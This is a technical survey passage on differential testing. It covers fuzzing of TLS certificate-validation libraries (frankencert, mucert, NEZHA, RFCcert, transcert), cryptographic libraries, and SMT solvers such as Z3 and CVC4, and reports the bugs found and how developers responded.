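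Brubaker and colleagues had found thousands of such certificates on the internet, some from makers of networked devices and others from home-made issuers with names like "localhost". An ordinary client would not trust a home-made issuer, so the total doesn't show how many people could have carried out the attack. The flaw affected every GnuTLS release before 3.1.21, and 3.2 releases before 3.2.11, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2014-1959* (2014), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.

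### Restricted authorities and stolen keys

A root authority may let a company run its own intermediate authority under two restrictions. A name constraint limits it to issuing certificates for certain names, for example those under enterprise.com, and a path length of 0 stops it from creating further authorities. If someone steals the company's key, the restrictions should stop the thief from impersonating other sites. MatrixSSL ignored both restrictions, so a client that used it would have accepted a certificate for google.com from the thief. MatrixSSL was designed for embedded devices, and Brubaker and colleagues thought makers of these devices were especially likely to have such restricted authorities.

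The missing key-usage checks had a similar effect. Software companies sign their programs with special certificates that are not supposed to identify web servers. Four of the eight libraries accepted these certificates for servers, so an attacker who stole a company's code-signing key could also have impersonated its website. Debian's *CVE-2014-2903* records this flaw for CyaSSL.

### One warning in place of another

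When a browser rejects a certificate, it often lets the user continue after a warning, so it matters which warning the user sees. A certificate that expired yesterday usually means an administrator forgot to renew it, whereas an untrusted issuer means the server could belong to anyone.

For this test, Brubaker and colleagues made certificates with every combination of three problems, rather than using frankencerts. The problems were an untrusted issuer, a past expiry date and the wrong hostname. Three of the browsers reported the following problems.

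| Problems in the certificate | Firefox 20 | Chrome 30 on Linux | Safari 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | Untrusted issuer | Untrusted issuer | Untrusted issuer |
| Untrusted issuer, expired | Both | Expired | Expired |
| Untrusted issuer, expired, wrong hostname | All three | Wrong hostname | Expired |

An attacker could therefore have sent users of Safari or Chrome on Linux a forged gmail.com certificate that had expired the day before, and the browser's warning would have mentioned only the expiry. The internet company Netcraft had reported the same problem in October 2013, in *US government aiding spying against itself*.

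The fault came from NSS, which returned only the expiry error by default. An application could get a full list of errors through an optional argument. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used its own software layer on top of NSS that could request this list.

Brubaker and colleagues call expiry a low-risk warning that users have learned to ignore. But they also cite a large study by Akhawe and Felt, which found that users were less likely to click through an expiry warning than one about an untrusted issuer. If so, showing the expiry warning instead of the issuer warning may have made some users more cautious, though they would still have been basing their decision on the wrong problem.

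### Who was right

Brubaker and colleagues write that differential testing "has no false positives", because every disagreement reflects a real difference between the programs. The difference may not be a bug, though, so the researchers had to read the source code behind every discrepancy. Some discrepancies were harmless. For example, the researchers generated version 1 certificates with a correctly set CA bit, which version 1 certificates aren't supposed to have. OpenSSL, GnuTLS, CyaSSL and MatrixSSL accepted these and the other libraries rejected them, but neither choice seemed to create a security risk.

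A majority vote would have given the wrong answer in at least one case. RFC 5280 allows a chain in which an intermediate authority has a path length of 0 and the last certificate, the server's own, also has its CA bit set. This is valid because the path length doesn't apply to the last certificate. Six of the eight libraries rejected such chains, as did the browsers. Only GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted them, and MatrixSSL was right by accident, because it ignored path lengths. The libraries split four to four on key usage in server certificates, so there was no majority.

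Jana also mistakenly wrote in the first email that GnuTLS ignored path lengths. When Mavrogiannopoulos disagreed, Jana quoted a function from the source code that read the path length without using it. Mavrogiannopoulos replied that a different function verified certificates, and asked for a chain that GnuTLS wrongly accepted. Jana then discovered that the researchers had used version 3.1.0 for this test instead of 3.1.9. Mavrogiannopoulos explained that the developers had added the check in 3.1.4. In the published paper, the researchers correctly report that GnuTLS enforces path lengths.

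Other discrepancies were deliberate. GnuTLS had once checked key usage, but users complained because administrators often filled in the field incorrectly. Mavrogiannopoulos saw little point in being strict when other software wasn't, since GnuTLS then looked broken. He had ignored unknown critical extensions because a single company had once controlled most certificate-generating software and could have shut GnuTLS out by adding a critical extension of its own. Lutomirski objected that ignoring critical extensions made it impossible to repair the certificate system by adding new restrictions. Another message in *SSL certificate validation bugs in GnuTLS* reported that only two authorities had issued certificates with non-standard critical extensions in the previous two years, for a total of 629. This suggests that rejecting such certificates would have affected few websites.

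Name constraints were harder to settle. Mavrogiannopoulos called the rules "a mess", and Jana answered that several other libraries supported them. But the researchers had tested only constraints on internet names, while RFC 5280 makes a different type mandatory. Mavrogiannopoulos concluded that people already expected something different from what the standard required. When he added support for name constraints, he reported finding only one trusted root certificate that used them, and it broke the standard in two ways. Antoine Delignat-Lavaud, whom Mavrogiannopoulos quotes, pointed out that authorities avoided name constraints partly because libraries supported them badly, so nothing would change if libraries waited for authorities to use them first.

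Four of the library teams responded with fixes or plans for them. CyaSSL's developers promised that their next major version would correct everything. MatrixSSL's developers agreed to reject version 1 intermediates and check path lengths, but left many other checks to the applications that use the library. Libraries continued to disagree about key usage long afterwards. The user dulanshuangqiao (2025) reported in *GnuTLS accepted certificate with wrong value for Keyusage extension* that GnuTLS accepted a certificate that wolfSSL, the successor to CyaSSL, rejected.

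### Errors that several libraries shared

The table of flaws shows much more overlap than Yang and colleagues found among compilers. CyaSSL appears in five rows, and GnuTLS and MatrixSSL appear in the same five. A tester who compared only these three libraries would have missed all of those flaws in CyaSSL. Brubaker and colleagues found them because OpenSSL, NSS, OpenJDK and Bouncy Castle performed the checks.

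Part of the explanation is that two libraries that both get a yes/no question wrong always give the same answer. The libraries were also not fully independent, even if nobody had copied any code. GnuTLS's developers removed a correct check partly because other libraries didn't have it. Certificate software has to work with the certificates people use, so developers of a strict library are under pressure to make it as lax as its competitors. When they do, the libraries agree more often, which leaves fewer discrepancies to find.

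All eight libraries also accepted 512-bit RSA keys, a shared weakness that comparing them could not reveal. Brubaker and colleagues found it by testing key sizes separately. Among the browsers, only Opera warned that such a key was weak. The libraries' developers may have expected applications to check key size, but a client that relied on any of these libraries without doing its own check would still have accepted a weak key.

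Frankencerts also missed a serious GnuTLS bug that became public in early 2014. GnuTLS treated certain errors in reading a malformed certificate as successful validation, which let an attacker impersonate a server. Frankencerts could not trigger the bug because the generator always produced certificates in a readable format. They also could not test extensions that were absent from the original collection. The generator recombined parts at random and could not focus on promising certificates the way later tools do.

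## Certificate parsers and cryptographic libraries after 2014

The frankencert generator did not use the results of earlier tests to choose new certificates. Later tools track how the libraries process each new certificate and use that information to decide which certificates to alter next. Testers now also compare other parts of TLS libraries, including the underlying cryptographic operations, where two correct programs often have to produce exactly the same number.

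### Keeping certificates that reach new code

Chen and Su, in *Guided Differential Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2015), describe mucert, which starts from 1,006 real certificates that the frankencert group had collected. It keeps a set of this size and changes it one certificate at a time:

1. It picks a certificate at random and applies one of 37 mutations, such as deleting an extension or inserting another certificate into the chain. It takes much of the new material from other real certificates, so the result usually remains readable.
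2. It measures how many lines of OpenSSL's code the altered set reaches.
3. If the number has not fallen, it keeps the change. If the number has fallen, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows.

In an example from Chen and Su, the set covers 7,200 lines before a change. If it covers 7,180 afterwards, mucert keeps the change with probability e^(−0.033 × 20), or about 52%. If the loss is 30 lines, the probability is 37%.

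Chen and Su compared mucert, which can keep a change that loses coverage, with a greedy version that accepted only increases. Both versions reached about 7,700 lines of OpenSSL, but the greedy one found three or four distinct discrepancies per run, while mucert found between 17 and 28. Mucert's coverage was close to its peak after about 400 steps, but most of the discrepancies came from sets it produced between steps 1,200 and 2,500. Yang had similarly seen Csmith keep finding compiler crashes long after its coverage had levelled off.

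Mucert is slow because it measures coverage at every step. Its fastest run took two hours to produce 1,006 certificates, while the frankencert generator made 100,000 in about six minutes. But those 100,000 revealed only 13 distinct discrepancies, so Mucert's extra time was worthwhile.

Chen and Su sent the developers more than 20 discrepancies and another 357 certificates that caused disagreements. Mbed TLS (formerly PolarSSL) began to reject certificates with two copies of the same extension, which RFC 5280 forbids. OpenSSL's security team replied that many certificates break the rules and that it could not reject them all unless security was clearly at stake. Chrome had let the testers import invalid certificates by hand, and its developers said this was intentional because a user who imports a certificate is choosing to trust it. Chen and Su had not found a way to exploit any of the discrepancies.

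### Keeping inputs that separate the programs

Mucert monitors only OpenSSL while it generates certificates, so it can't detect when a change affects the other libraries. The tool presented in *NEZHA* (Petsios, Tang and colleagues, 2017) monitors all the programs together and keeps any input that produces a new combination of behaviours. The behaviour can be the error code that each program returns or the path each takes through its code.

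The paper's example has two programs that check a version number. Program A rejects odd numbers, then numbers outside the range 1 to 7. Program B rejects numbers outside the range 3 to 7, then odd numbers. They disagree only about version 2, which A accepts and B rejects. The tester starts with versions 7, 0 and 1.

| Version | Program A | Program B | Reaches new code? | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
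| 7 | Rejects as odd | Rejects as odd | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | Rejects as out of range | Rejects as out of range | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Rejects as odd | Rejects as out of range | No | Yes |

A coverage-guided tool discards version 1, because versions 7 and 0 have already exercised every line it reaches. NEZHA keeps it, because the two programs have not produced this pair of reasons before. A later mutation adds 1 to it, giving version 2, which A accepts and B rejects. NEZHA would discard version 9, because it produces the same pair of reasons as version 1.

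Petsios and colleagues tested six libraries, including LibreSSL and BoringSSL, both descended from OpenSSL. They gave NEZHA, mucert and the frankencert generator the same 100 groups of 1,000 real certificates, none of which initially made the libraries disagree. NEZHA found 521 unique differences, mucert 19 and the frankencert generator 10. NEZHA found none when its selection rule was switched off.

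The new rule accounts for less of NEZHA's success than these numbers suggest. When Petsios and colleagues made NEZHA select inputs by their coverage of all six libraries instead, it still found 400 differences, and the new rule found 30% more. NEZHA also missed 15 of mucert's 19 differences and three of the frankencert generator's ten. Petsios and colleagues attribute these misses to how NEZHA mutates its inputs. It alters bytes without using the structure of a certificate, whereas the other two tools can move a whole extension from one certificate to another.

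NEZHA has no built-in knowledge of certificates, so it also works on other formats. Testing with it showed that the virus scanner ClamAV did not scan programs with an odd value in one header field, although Linux runs them. An attacker could therefore have hidden malware in such a program.

It also found that LibreSSL misread some certificate dates. A certificate can give a date in a 13-character format with a two-digit year or a 15-character format with a four-digit year, and a tag indicates which. LibreSSL ignored the tag and went by the length. Petsios and colleagues give the example of 201201010101Z, tagged as having a four-digit year but with the seconds missing. Other libraries read it as 1 January 2012. LibreSSL counted 13 characters, assumed a two-digit year and read it as 1 December 2020, so it could accept a certificate that had expired years earlier. GnuTLS accepted certificates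 with a malformed start date. Within a week, developers confirmed and fixed all the vulnerabilities the group reported.

### Taking the answer from the standard

Mucert and NEZHA still can't detect an error that all the libraries share. RFCcert (2018) avoids this limitation by using the text of the standard as the oracle. Internet standards mark their requirements with words such as MUST and SHOULD, so a program can extract many of the rules automatically. RFCcert then builds certificates that each obey or break a particular rule.

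The patent text for the method, *RFC-directed differential testing method of certificate validation in SSL/TLS implementations*, describes comparing each library's verdict with the one the standard requires. A mismatch is a bug, explained by the rule the library broke. A library's conformance ratio is the share of its verdicts that match.

If every library accepts a certificate with two copies of an extension, comparing them reveals no error. RFCcert counts them all as wrong because it compares each result with the expected answer, which is "reject". An expected answer would also have shown which libraries were wrong in the frankencert study when most of them rejected valid chains.

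The results therefore depend on the tester reading the standard correctly, and on the standard being clear. RFC 5280 requires serial numbers to be positive, but it also tells users to gracefully handle the zero or negative ones that some authorities issue, so it is unclear whether a library that rejects them is at fault. Nie, Wan and colleagues, in *Coverage-directed Differential Testing of X.509 Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2023), add that RFCcert can miss rules that are phrased without the usual keywords or that appear in another document. RFCcert also tests rules one at a time, in chains of only two certificates, so it can't find bugs that need a combination of rules.

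### Transcert and the trouble with counting

Nie and colleagues, including Chen and Su, built transcert, a successor to mucert. It keeps a graph of the distinct OpenSSL coverage patterns its certificates have produced and the mutations that led from one to another, and uses it to choose what to mutate next. They compared transcert with three earlier tools on five libraries. The first two columns give averages over ten runs.

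| Tool | Unique differences in 10,000 iterations | In 30,000 iterations | In one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| transcert | 71 | 108 | 31 |
| NEZHA, rebuilt | 50 | 76 | 40 |
| frankencert | 6 | 6 | 6 |

RFCcert found ten differences, but it used only 89 certificates to do so. Per certificate, it was far more productive than transcert.

NEZHA found more than transcert in an hour, as the last column shows, because its iterations take about half a second each and transcert's take about eight. The original NEZHA no longer compiled, so Nie and colleagues wrote their own version with transcert's certificate-aware mutations. These changes may have made NEZHA better or worse.

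These figures can't be set beside those from other papers, because each group defines a difference in its own way.

| Tool | When two disagreements count as different |
|---|---|
| frankencert | The programs' combined answers differ, including any error codes |
| mucert | A different set of programs accepts the certificate |
| NEZHA | The combined error codes differ, and at least one program accepts and one rejects |
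| transcert | The combined verdicts and error messages differ, and at least one program accepts and one rejects |

With nine programs, mucert can report at most 2⁹ − 2 = 510 distinct discrepancies, since a certificate that all nine accept or all nine reject is not a disagreement. NEZHA's total has no such limit and depends on how detailed the error codes are. When Petsios and colleagues restricted OpenSSL, LibreSSL and BoringSSL to 32 codes, NEZHA found far fewer differences, and with 16 it found none. Part of the drop occurred because NEZHA uses the codes to choose its inputs, so having fewer codes weakened its search.

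The number of disagreements found also depends on how many libraries are compared. Over the whole NEZHA study, the six libraries disagreed in 764 ways, but no two of them disagreed in more than 33. OpenSSL and BoringSSL disagreed in only one. OpenSSL disagreed with LibreSSL, a related library, in ten ways and with the unrelated wolfSSL in eight, so these counts are a poor guide to how independent two libraries are.

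Studies report very different numbers of discrepancies found with the frankencert generator. Brubaker and colleagues reported 208, which Chen and Su count as nine. Petsios and colleagues found ten with 10 million new frankencerts, and Nie and colleagues found six with 10,000. The libraries changed between studies, but so did the definitions of a discrepancy.

It is better to count underlying causes than differences, although someone has to work out the causes by hand. Nie and colleagues traced 52 unique differences to 17 causes and believed that eleven of these were previously unreported. Six of the eleven concerned revocation lists, in which an authority names certificates that clients should no longer trust.

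One revocation list gave a certificate a revocation date far in the future, such as 2088. Mbed TLS and NSS treated the entry as invalid and accepted the certificate, while OpenSSL and GnuTLS rejected it because it was on the list. A majority vote cannot decide which behavior is correct when the libraries split evenly, and Nie and colleagues know of no rule in the standards that does.

In another case, they deleted an authority's name from its own certificate and from the certificate below it. OpenSSL matched the two empty names and accepted the chain, while the other four libraries rejected it. The majority was right in this case, because RFC 5280 requires the issuer's name to be present. While studying such chains, the researchers noticed that the standard misleadingly describes the purpose of checking a chain. The working group responsible for the standard agreed that its terminology caused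 misunderstandings.

Even with guidance, these tools depend heavily on the certificates they start from. Nie and colleagues listed 459 rules in RFC 5280, of which transcert tested 120. It missed 165 of the others because its starting certificates lacked the necessary fields or values. For instance, none of them contained name constraints, so transcert tested none of the rules for that extension, which three of the libraries in the frankencert study had ignored.

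### Parsers and opening messages

Before a library can decide whether to accept a certificate, it has to parse the certificate's bytes into names, dates and other fields. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *SBDT*, compare libraries' parsers separately from their validation. Their tool searches a model of a certificate's structure for the part and the kind of change most likely to make the parsers disagree. It converts the parsers' output to a common form before comparing it, so that two ways of writing the same date don't count as a difference. It uses new discrepancies to guide the next search. The group reports finding new bugs and possible improvements in the parsers.

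Comparing the dates that parsers extract can reveal bugs that comparing their yes/no verdicts would miss, as LibreSSL's date bug shows. LibreSSL always misread the affected dates, but its verdict changed only if the current date fell between the correct date and the misread one. A tester who compares the extracted dates sees 2012 from one parser and 2020 from another, regardless of the current date.

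Walz and Sikora, in *Exploiting Dissent* (2017), tested another part of TLS, how five servers respond to a ClientHello. A client sends this message to open a connection and list the options it supports. As with certificates, random bytes and perfectly valid messages make poor tests, so their tool converts a message into a tree of fields, alters a few of them and converts it back, producing a message that breaks only one or two rules. The tool then compares whether each server continues the connection or sends an error.

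Walz and Sikora's messages caused more disagreements than those from NEZHA and exposed several bugs, including a serious vulnerability in MatrixSSL 3.8.4. Some disagreements pointed to imprecise wording in the TLS specification, which is spread over nearly a hundred documents. They tested only the opening message, partly because cryptography plays no role in it. Later in the exchange, both sides use fresh random numbers and secret keys, and a tester has to keep track of these to build a message that a server will accept.

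### Comparing cryptographic operations

Cryptographic operations are in one way easier to compare than certificate checks, because many of them have exactly one right answer. The inverse of 7 modulo 31 is 9, because 7 × 9 = 63, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 31. A library that returns 10 has a bug, and its developers can't defend the result by saying that users expect it or that other libraries return it too. Outputs are also often long. The widely used hash function SHA-256 reduces any message to a 256-bit number, which makes chance matches even less likely than they were with Csmith's checksums.

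Guido Vranken's Cryptofuzz turns a fuzzer's random bytes into an operation with all its inputs, such as encrypting a certain message with a certain cipher and key. It passes the same operation to every library that supports it and reports an error if two of them return different results. It can also pass the message to a library in several pieces, which should not change the result. Cryptofuzz has found wrong results, crashes and memory errors in widely used libraries.

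Correct cryptographic libraries can still give different outputs. Some signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, so two correct libraries will produce different signatures for the same message. The tester has to fix the random number or have each library check the other's signature, which gives only a yes/no answer. Libraries may also legitimately refuse an unusual input, such as a very short key. If one library refuses such an input and another returns a result, the difference is a matter of policy, much as with certificates.

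Rare arithmetic errors are even harder to find. Suppose a library fails to carry a digit when one particular 64-bit part of an intermediate result is all ones. Random inputs trigger this about once in 2⁶⁴ tests, or once in about 580,000 years at a million tests per second. Code coverage offers little help, because cryptographers try to write code that runs the same instructions whatever the secret values are, so that attackers can't learn anything from its timing. An input that triggers the bug therefore reaches no new lines. Testers have to bias the fuzzer towards numbers likely to expose such errors, such as those next to a power of two, or work out the dangerous inputs in advance.

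Project Wycheproof, which Google started, collects dangerous inputs of this kind. Each test comes with its expected result, which is "valid", "invalid" or, where the standards allow either, "acceptable". A typical test is a signature of all zeros, which a faulty program may accept for any message. The x509-limbo collection does the same for certificates. Each of its tests contains a certificate chain, the roots to trust and the correct result.

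Like RFCcert, these collections can expose an error that every library makes, and a developer can run one in minutes after each code change. But they contain only cases that someone has thought of or already encountered. A differential fuzzer can find cases that nobody foresaw, which developers can then add to the collection with the correct result.

Fixed cases are also useful for new algorithms, which have few established libraries to compare. *From Public-Key Linting to Operational Post-Quantum X.509 Assurance for ML-KEM and ML-DSA* (2026) concerns certificates for two algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. It compares its checks with those of an existing tool on seven valid and ten invalid certificates. A second set has 26 certificates and private-key files from two sources. These are all valid, so they can show that a checker is too strict but not that it accepts invalid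 files.

### Chai, 2026

Accepting bad inputs is still the most common failure in the newest results. *Chai* (2026) reports more than 100 vulnerabilities and security bugs that a system of AI agents found in software for X.509 certificates, JWT and SAML. JWT and SAML are two kinds of signed message that one website can use to confirm a user's identity to another. Every bug in a library made the library accept a certificate chain, token or message that it should have rejected.

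Three of the certificate bugs are in widely used TLS libraries. One lets an attacker bypass wolfSSL's check of the certificate chain, and Chai's developers rate it as critical. In another, the library used by a major browser fails to enforce a restriction on certificates. The third is in a library that comes with major Linux distributions. These bugs are worrying because researchers had already been comparing such libraries for twelve years. Chai's developers confirmed every bug themselves and were still disclosing them to the maintainers when they published. The maintainers may disagree about some of them, as GnuTLS's did in 2014 when Jana wrongly reported that a check was missing.

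After finding that libraries disagree, Chai also traces the disagreement into the applications that use them, a step that the earlier tools left to people. A library's developers may reasonably leave a check to the application, and the application's developers may reasonably assume that the library has done it. Neither program looks wrong on its own, and a tester who compares only libraries might dismiss the difference as harmless. Chai found the rest of its bugs by tracing such ambiguities into applications.

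## Fuzzing SMT solvers, 2009 to 2026

An SMT solver checks whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. Developers can reasonably disagree about whether a library should reject an odd certificate, but this question has one right answer, so if one solver returns yes and another returns no, one of them has a bug. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers used such disagreements and a few related checks to find well over a thousand bugs in two widely used solvers, Microsoft's Z3 and the academic solver CVC4, whose successor is cvc5.

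### What a solver answers

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", which means that a formula can combine ordinary logic with statements about numbers, strings, arrays and other data. Solvers share an input language called SMT-LIB. The following two lines state conditions on a whole number x:

```
(assert (> x 6))
(assert (< x 4))
```

The operator comes first, so the first line requires x to be greater than 6. No number meets both conditions, so a correct solver answers "unsat" (unsatisfiable). If the second line had 9 in place of 4, the answer would be "sat", and the solver could also supply a model, which is a solution such as x = 7. The third possible answer is "unknown", which a solver may give because it ran out of time or because no method always works for that kind of formula, such as one that multiplies integer variables.

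Verification tools use solvers to look for counterexamples. Suppose a Java program computes y = x + 1, and its author claims that y is always greater than x. The tool uses the solver to check whether y = x + 1 and y ≤ x can both be true. The right answer is "sat", because adding 1 to the largest integer gives the most negative one. If a soundness bug makes the solver return "unsat", the tool reports that no counterexample exists and approves the faulty program. Amazon reportedly calls SMT solvers tens of millions of times a day to check the security of a service for its customers, according to *Fuzzing SMT Solvers via Two-Dimensional Input Space Exploration* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2021).

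The opposite error, "sat" for an unsatisfiable formula, usually causes a false alarm. It is also easier to catch, because anyone can substitute the solver's solution back into the formula. Sometimes the solver is right to answer "sat" but returns a wrong solution, which researchers call an invalid model bug. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) gives the example of a × b = 1, for which CVC4 returned a = −3/2 and b = −1/2, whose product is 3/4. Both Z3 and CVC4 have an option that checks for such errors automatically.

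An "unsat" answer means that no choice of values satisfies the formula, so there is no solution to substitute into it as a check. Trying every choice may be impossible, because there may be infinitely many. To catch a wrong "unsat", a tester needs another solver's answer for comparison, a formula whose answer is known in advance, or a proof.

### Few known bugs, 2009 to 2019

Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere of Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU) presented FuzzSMT, a fuzzer for SMT solvers, in 2009. It generates random formulas from a grammar, much as McKeeman's generator produced C programs, and finds soundness bugs only when solvers disagree. Their group also built a tool that shrinks failing formulas and another, VoteSMT, that runs several solvers and takes a majority vote, according to JKU's *Fuzzing and Delta-Debugging Tools*.

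Barrett (2009), in *New SMT debugging tools available*, told the SMT-LIB mailing list that many developers had "vowed never to make a new release without first running these tools". It is less clear which solvers had failed, because Winterer, Zhang and Su give different accounts in two 2020 papers. They count 16 defects in five solvers and none in Z3 in their paper on operator mutations, but report in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* that the fuzzer found bugs in CVC3 and in early versions of Z3.

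The solvers matured over the next ten years. The annual solver competition penalised wrong answers heavily, so developers had a strong reason to eliminate them. By October 2019, Z3's public issue tracker had recorded 146 soundness bugs in four and a half years, and CVC4's had recorded 42 in about nine years. Applications that used the solvers had exposed nearly all of these bugs. New fuzzers mostly targeted strings, which solvers had only recently begun to support, and found only a handful of bugs in Z3 and none in CVC4.

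These numbers could be low because ordinary use rarely exposes a wrong answer. A user who receives a false "unsat" sees a successful verification and has no reason to file a report. Many people instead took the numbers as a sign that the two solvers were very reliable.

### OpFuzz

Winterer and colleagues settled the question with OpFuzz, a program of just 212 lines. It works as follows:

1. It picks a seed at random from a large collection of existing formulas.
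2. It replaces one operator in the formula with another that accepts the same kinds of value and returns the same kind of result. For example, it can replace > with =, because both compare numbers and return true or false. It can't replace > with multiplication, because an assertion has to be true or false and a product is a number.
3. It gives the new formula to Z3 and CVC4. It saves the formula if either solver crashes or finds that its own solution is wrong, or if one solver answers "sat" and the other "unsat".
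4. It changes another operator in the new formula and runs the solvers again. After a few hundred such changes, it moves on to another seed.

In one of the paper's examples, the seed requires 2a/a > a × a > 1 for a real number a. OpFuzz can change the comparison to an equality, which gives 2a/a = a × a = 1, and then change the second multiplication to a division:

2a/a = a/a = 1

If a is not zero, 2a/a is 2 and the formula is false. But SMT-LIB allows division by zero to have any value, provided that the same division always has the same value. If a is 0, both fractions become 0/0, and the formula is true if 0/0 is 1. The correct result is therefore "sat", but Z3 returned "unsat".

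Winterer and colleagues used 318,813 seed files, most from the SMT-LIB benchmark collection and the rest from the two solvers' own test suites. The competition draws on the same benchmarks, so the developers already had good reason to make their solvers handle these formulas correctly. The seeds themselves very rarely triggered a bug. The results for September 2019 to September 2020 were as follows:

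| | Z3 | CVC4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 811 | 281 | 1,092 |
| Confirmed by developers | 578 | 241 | 819 |
| Fixed | 521 | 164 | 685 |
| Confirmed soundness bugs | 157 | 27 | 184 |
| Confirmed invalid model bugs | 83 | 19 | 102 |
| Confirmed crashes | 316 | 185 | 501 |

Soundness bugs made up 22% of the confirmed bugs. In one year, OpFuzz found about as many of them as the two issue trackers had recorded up to October 2019. The earlier counts were evidently low because people seldom noticed wrong answers.

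Of the 819 bugs, 489 appeared in the solvers' default modes. The bugs clustered in certain theories. Of Z3's 157 soundness bugs, 56 involved strings and about 50 involved non-linear arithmetic, where formulas multiply variables by each other. Far fewer involved linear arithmetic, which is older and easier for solvers.

### The causes of the bugs

Winterer and colleagues matched 377 fixes in Z3 and 101 in CVC4 to individual bug reports. Most of the fixes changed fewer than 100 lines. Many changed ten or fewer, and in most of these the developers had overlooked a special case.

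The weakest parts of both solvers were non-linear arithmetic and the rewriters, which replace an expression with a simpler one that should mean the same. A rewriter does a similar job to a compiler's optimiser, where Yang and colleagues had found most of their GCC bugs. Three examples show how small the mistakes could be:

- **An operator with three inputs.** The operator "bvxnor" compares two bits and returns 1 if they are equal. With three inputs, a solver should apply it to the first two and then to the result and the third. For 1, 1 and 1, this gives 1. Z3 instead combined all three with "exclusive or", which gives 1, and reversed the result to get 0. The two methods agree when there are only two inputs.
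- **A loop that stopped too early.** One formula required three true-or-false values to be all different, which is impossible. Z3 answered "sat" because its code skipped the last value. The developer fixed this by deleting two characters.
- **The square root of a negative number.** CVC4 replaced the square root of x with a number y such that y × y = x. No real y meets this condition for a negative x, so CVC4 answered "unsat". As with division by zero, the square root should have been allowed to take any value. The repair changed 126 lines in five files.

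Some repairs were much larger. CVC4's developers fixed one crash by removing a whole component, a change of 1,162 lines, and planned to redesign it. They also replaced a faulty set of rewriting rules, which took 588 lines. Bugs that lead to redesigns are likely to matter, although Winterer and colleagues did not measure how often any of them affected real users.

Winterer and colleagues mostly used C-Reduce to shorten the bug-triggering formulas. It was built for C programs but also worked well on SMT-LIB files. After reduction, 90% of the formulas were shorter than 600 bytes. Developers usually fixed the bugs with the shortest formulas within hours, while those with the longest took about half a month.

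### New expressions and unusual settings

OpFuzz never changes the overall shape of a formula, and most operators have only two or three possible replacements, so each seed has a limited number of variants. As developers fixed the bugs these variants could expose, OpFuzz reached the same saturation as the compiler fuzzers.

*Generative Type-Aware Mutation for Testing SMT Solvers* (Park, Winterer and colleagues, 2021) describes TypeFuzz, which removes this limit by building new expressions. TypeFuzz chooses a part of the seed to replace and an operator that returns the same type of value, then fills in the operator's inputs with other parts of the seed.

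One seed formula joins a string x to itself, converts the result to a number and requires the negative of that number to be greater than 0. TypeFuzz replaced the first x with the string "0", which it made by applying the integer-to-string operator to the 0 at the end of the seed. The new formula is true if "0" followed by x converts to a negative number. In SMT-LIB, any string that contains a non-digit converts to −1, so x could be the letter "a". CVC4 correctly answered "sat", but Z3 answered "unsat".

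In about eight months of 2021, Park and colleagues reported 237 bugs in Z3 and CVC4, of which developers confirmed 189 and fixed 176. Seventy-three were soundness bugs, a larger share than with OpFuzz. Eighteen of these were in CVC4's default mode, where OpFuzz had found eleven in a year. Seven of the eighteen were at least two years old, so they had been there throughout the earlier campaigns. Because of the oldest, CVC4 had returned "unsat" for a satisfiable string formula for almost four years.

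TypeFuzz can use only the constants that the seed already contains. If a bug appears only when a string has length 5 and the seed contains no 5, TypeFuzz can't trigger it.

Yao and colleagues' Falcon varies the solver's settings as well as the formula. Z3 had 574 options at the time and CVC4 had 457, far too many to try in every combination. Most have no effect on a given formula. For instance, an option for handling text patterns doesn't matter if the formula contains only integers.

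Falcon first learns which options matter for which operators. It generates formulas with only a few kinds of operator, changes one option at a time, and records whether this affects the answer, the running time or the code the solver executes. In the main campaign, it generates a new formula and varies the options relevant to it, favouring settings that reach more of the solver's code. It then compares the same solver's answers under different settings.

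This comparison needs only one solver, but all the settings share a lot of code. A bug in the code that reads the formula will probably make every setting give the same wrong answer. Falcon works best for finding bugs in methods that the user can switch between, such as Z3's two engines for solving string formulas.

From March to August 2020, Yao and colleagues reported 698 bugs, of which developers confirmed 518 and fixed 469. The confirmed bugs were 104 wrong answers or invalid models, 404 crashes and 10 performance problems. Only 40 of them appeared without extra options, and 240 needed at least three. Many ordinary users would never have encountered them. But Falcon also exposed dozens of bugs in a new arithmetic solver that had become Z3's default, and a Z3 developer wrote that the reports helped make Z3 "solid for unsuspecting and innocent users".

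### Formulas with a known answer

Comparing Z3 with CVC4 doesn't help if only one of them supports the feature under test, or if one answers "unknown". It also misses any formula that both solvers get wrong. In these cases, a tester can construct a formula whose right answer is known in advance.

Winterer and colleagues do this by joining two formulas, a method they call semantic fusion. Take these two satisfiable formulas:

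- x > 0 and x > 1
- y < 0 and y < 1

Joining them with "and" gives a satisfiable formula, but an easy one, because a solver can deal with x and y separately. Semantic fusion connects them through a new variable z, which stands for x + y. It follows that x = z − y and y = z − x. The tester replaces some occurrences of x and y accordingly:

x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1

The solver must now handle three connected variables. The tester already knows a solution, because x = 2 satisfies the first formula and y = −1 satisfies the second, which makes z = 1. Substituting these values gives 2 > 0, 2 > 1, −1 < 0 and −1 < 1. If a solver returns "unsat", it has a soundness bug, and the tester can show this without a second solver.

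Unsatisfiable formulas need an extra condition. Consider "x > 0 and x < 0" and "y ≠ y", neither of which can be true. Replacing the second x and the first y, and joining the results with "and", gives:

x > 0 and z − y < 0 and z − x ≠ y

This formula is satisfiable, for example with x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, because z does not have to equal x + y. The tester therefore adds the equation z = x + y, which makes z − y equal to x again and restores the contradiction. Winterer and colleagues also join unsatisfiable formulas with "or" instead of "and", so that the solver has to refute both.

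The tester can also use multiplication instead of addition. If z stands for x × y, the tester can replace x with z/y, which turns a linear formula into a non-linear one. For strings, z can be x followed by y, and the tester recovers x by taking the first part of z.

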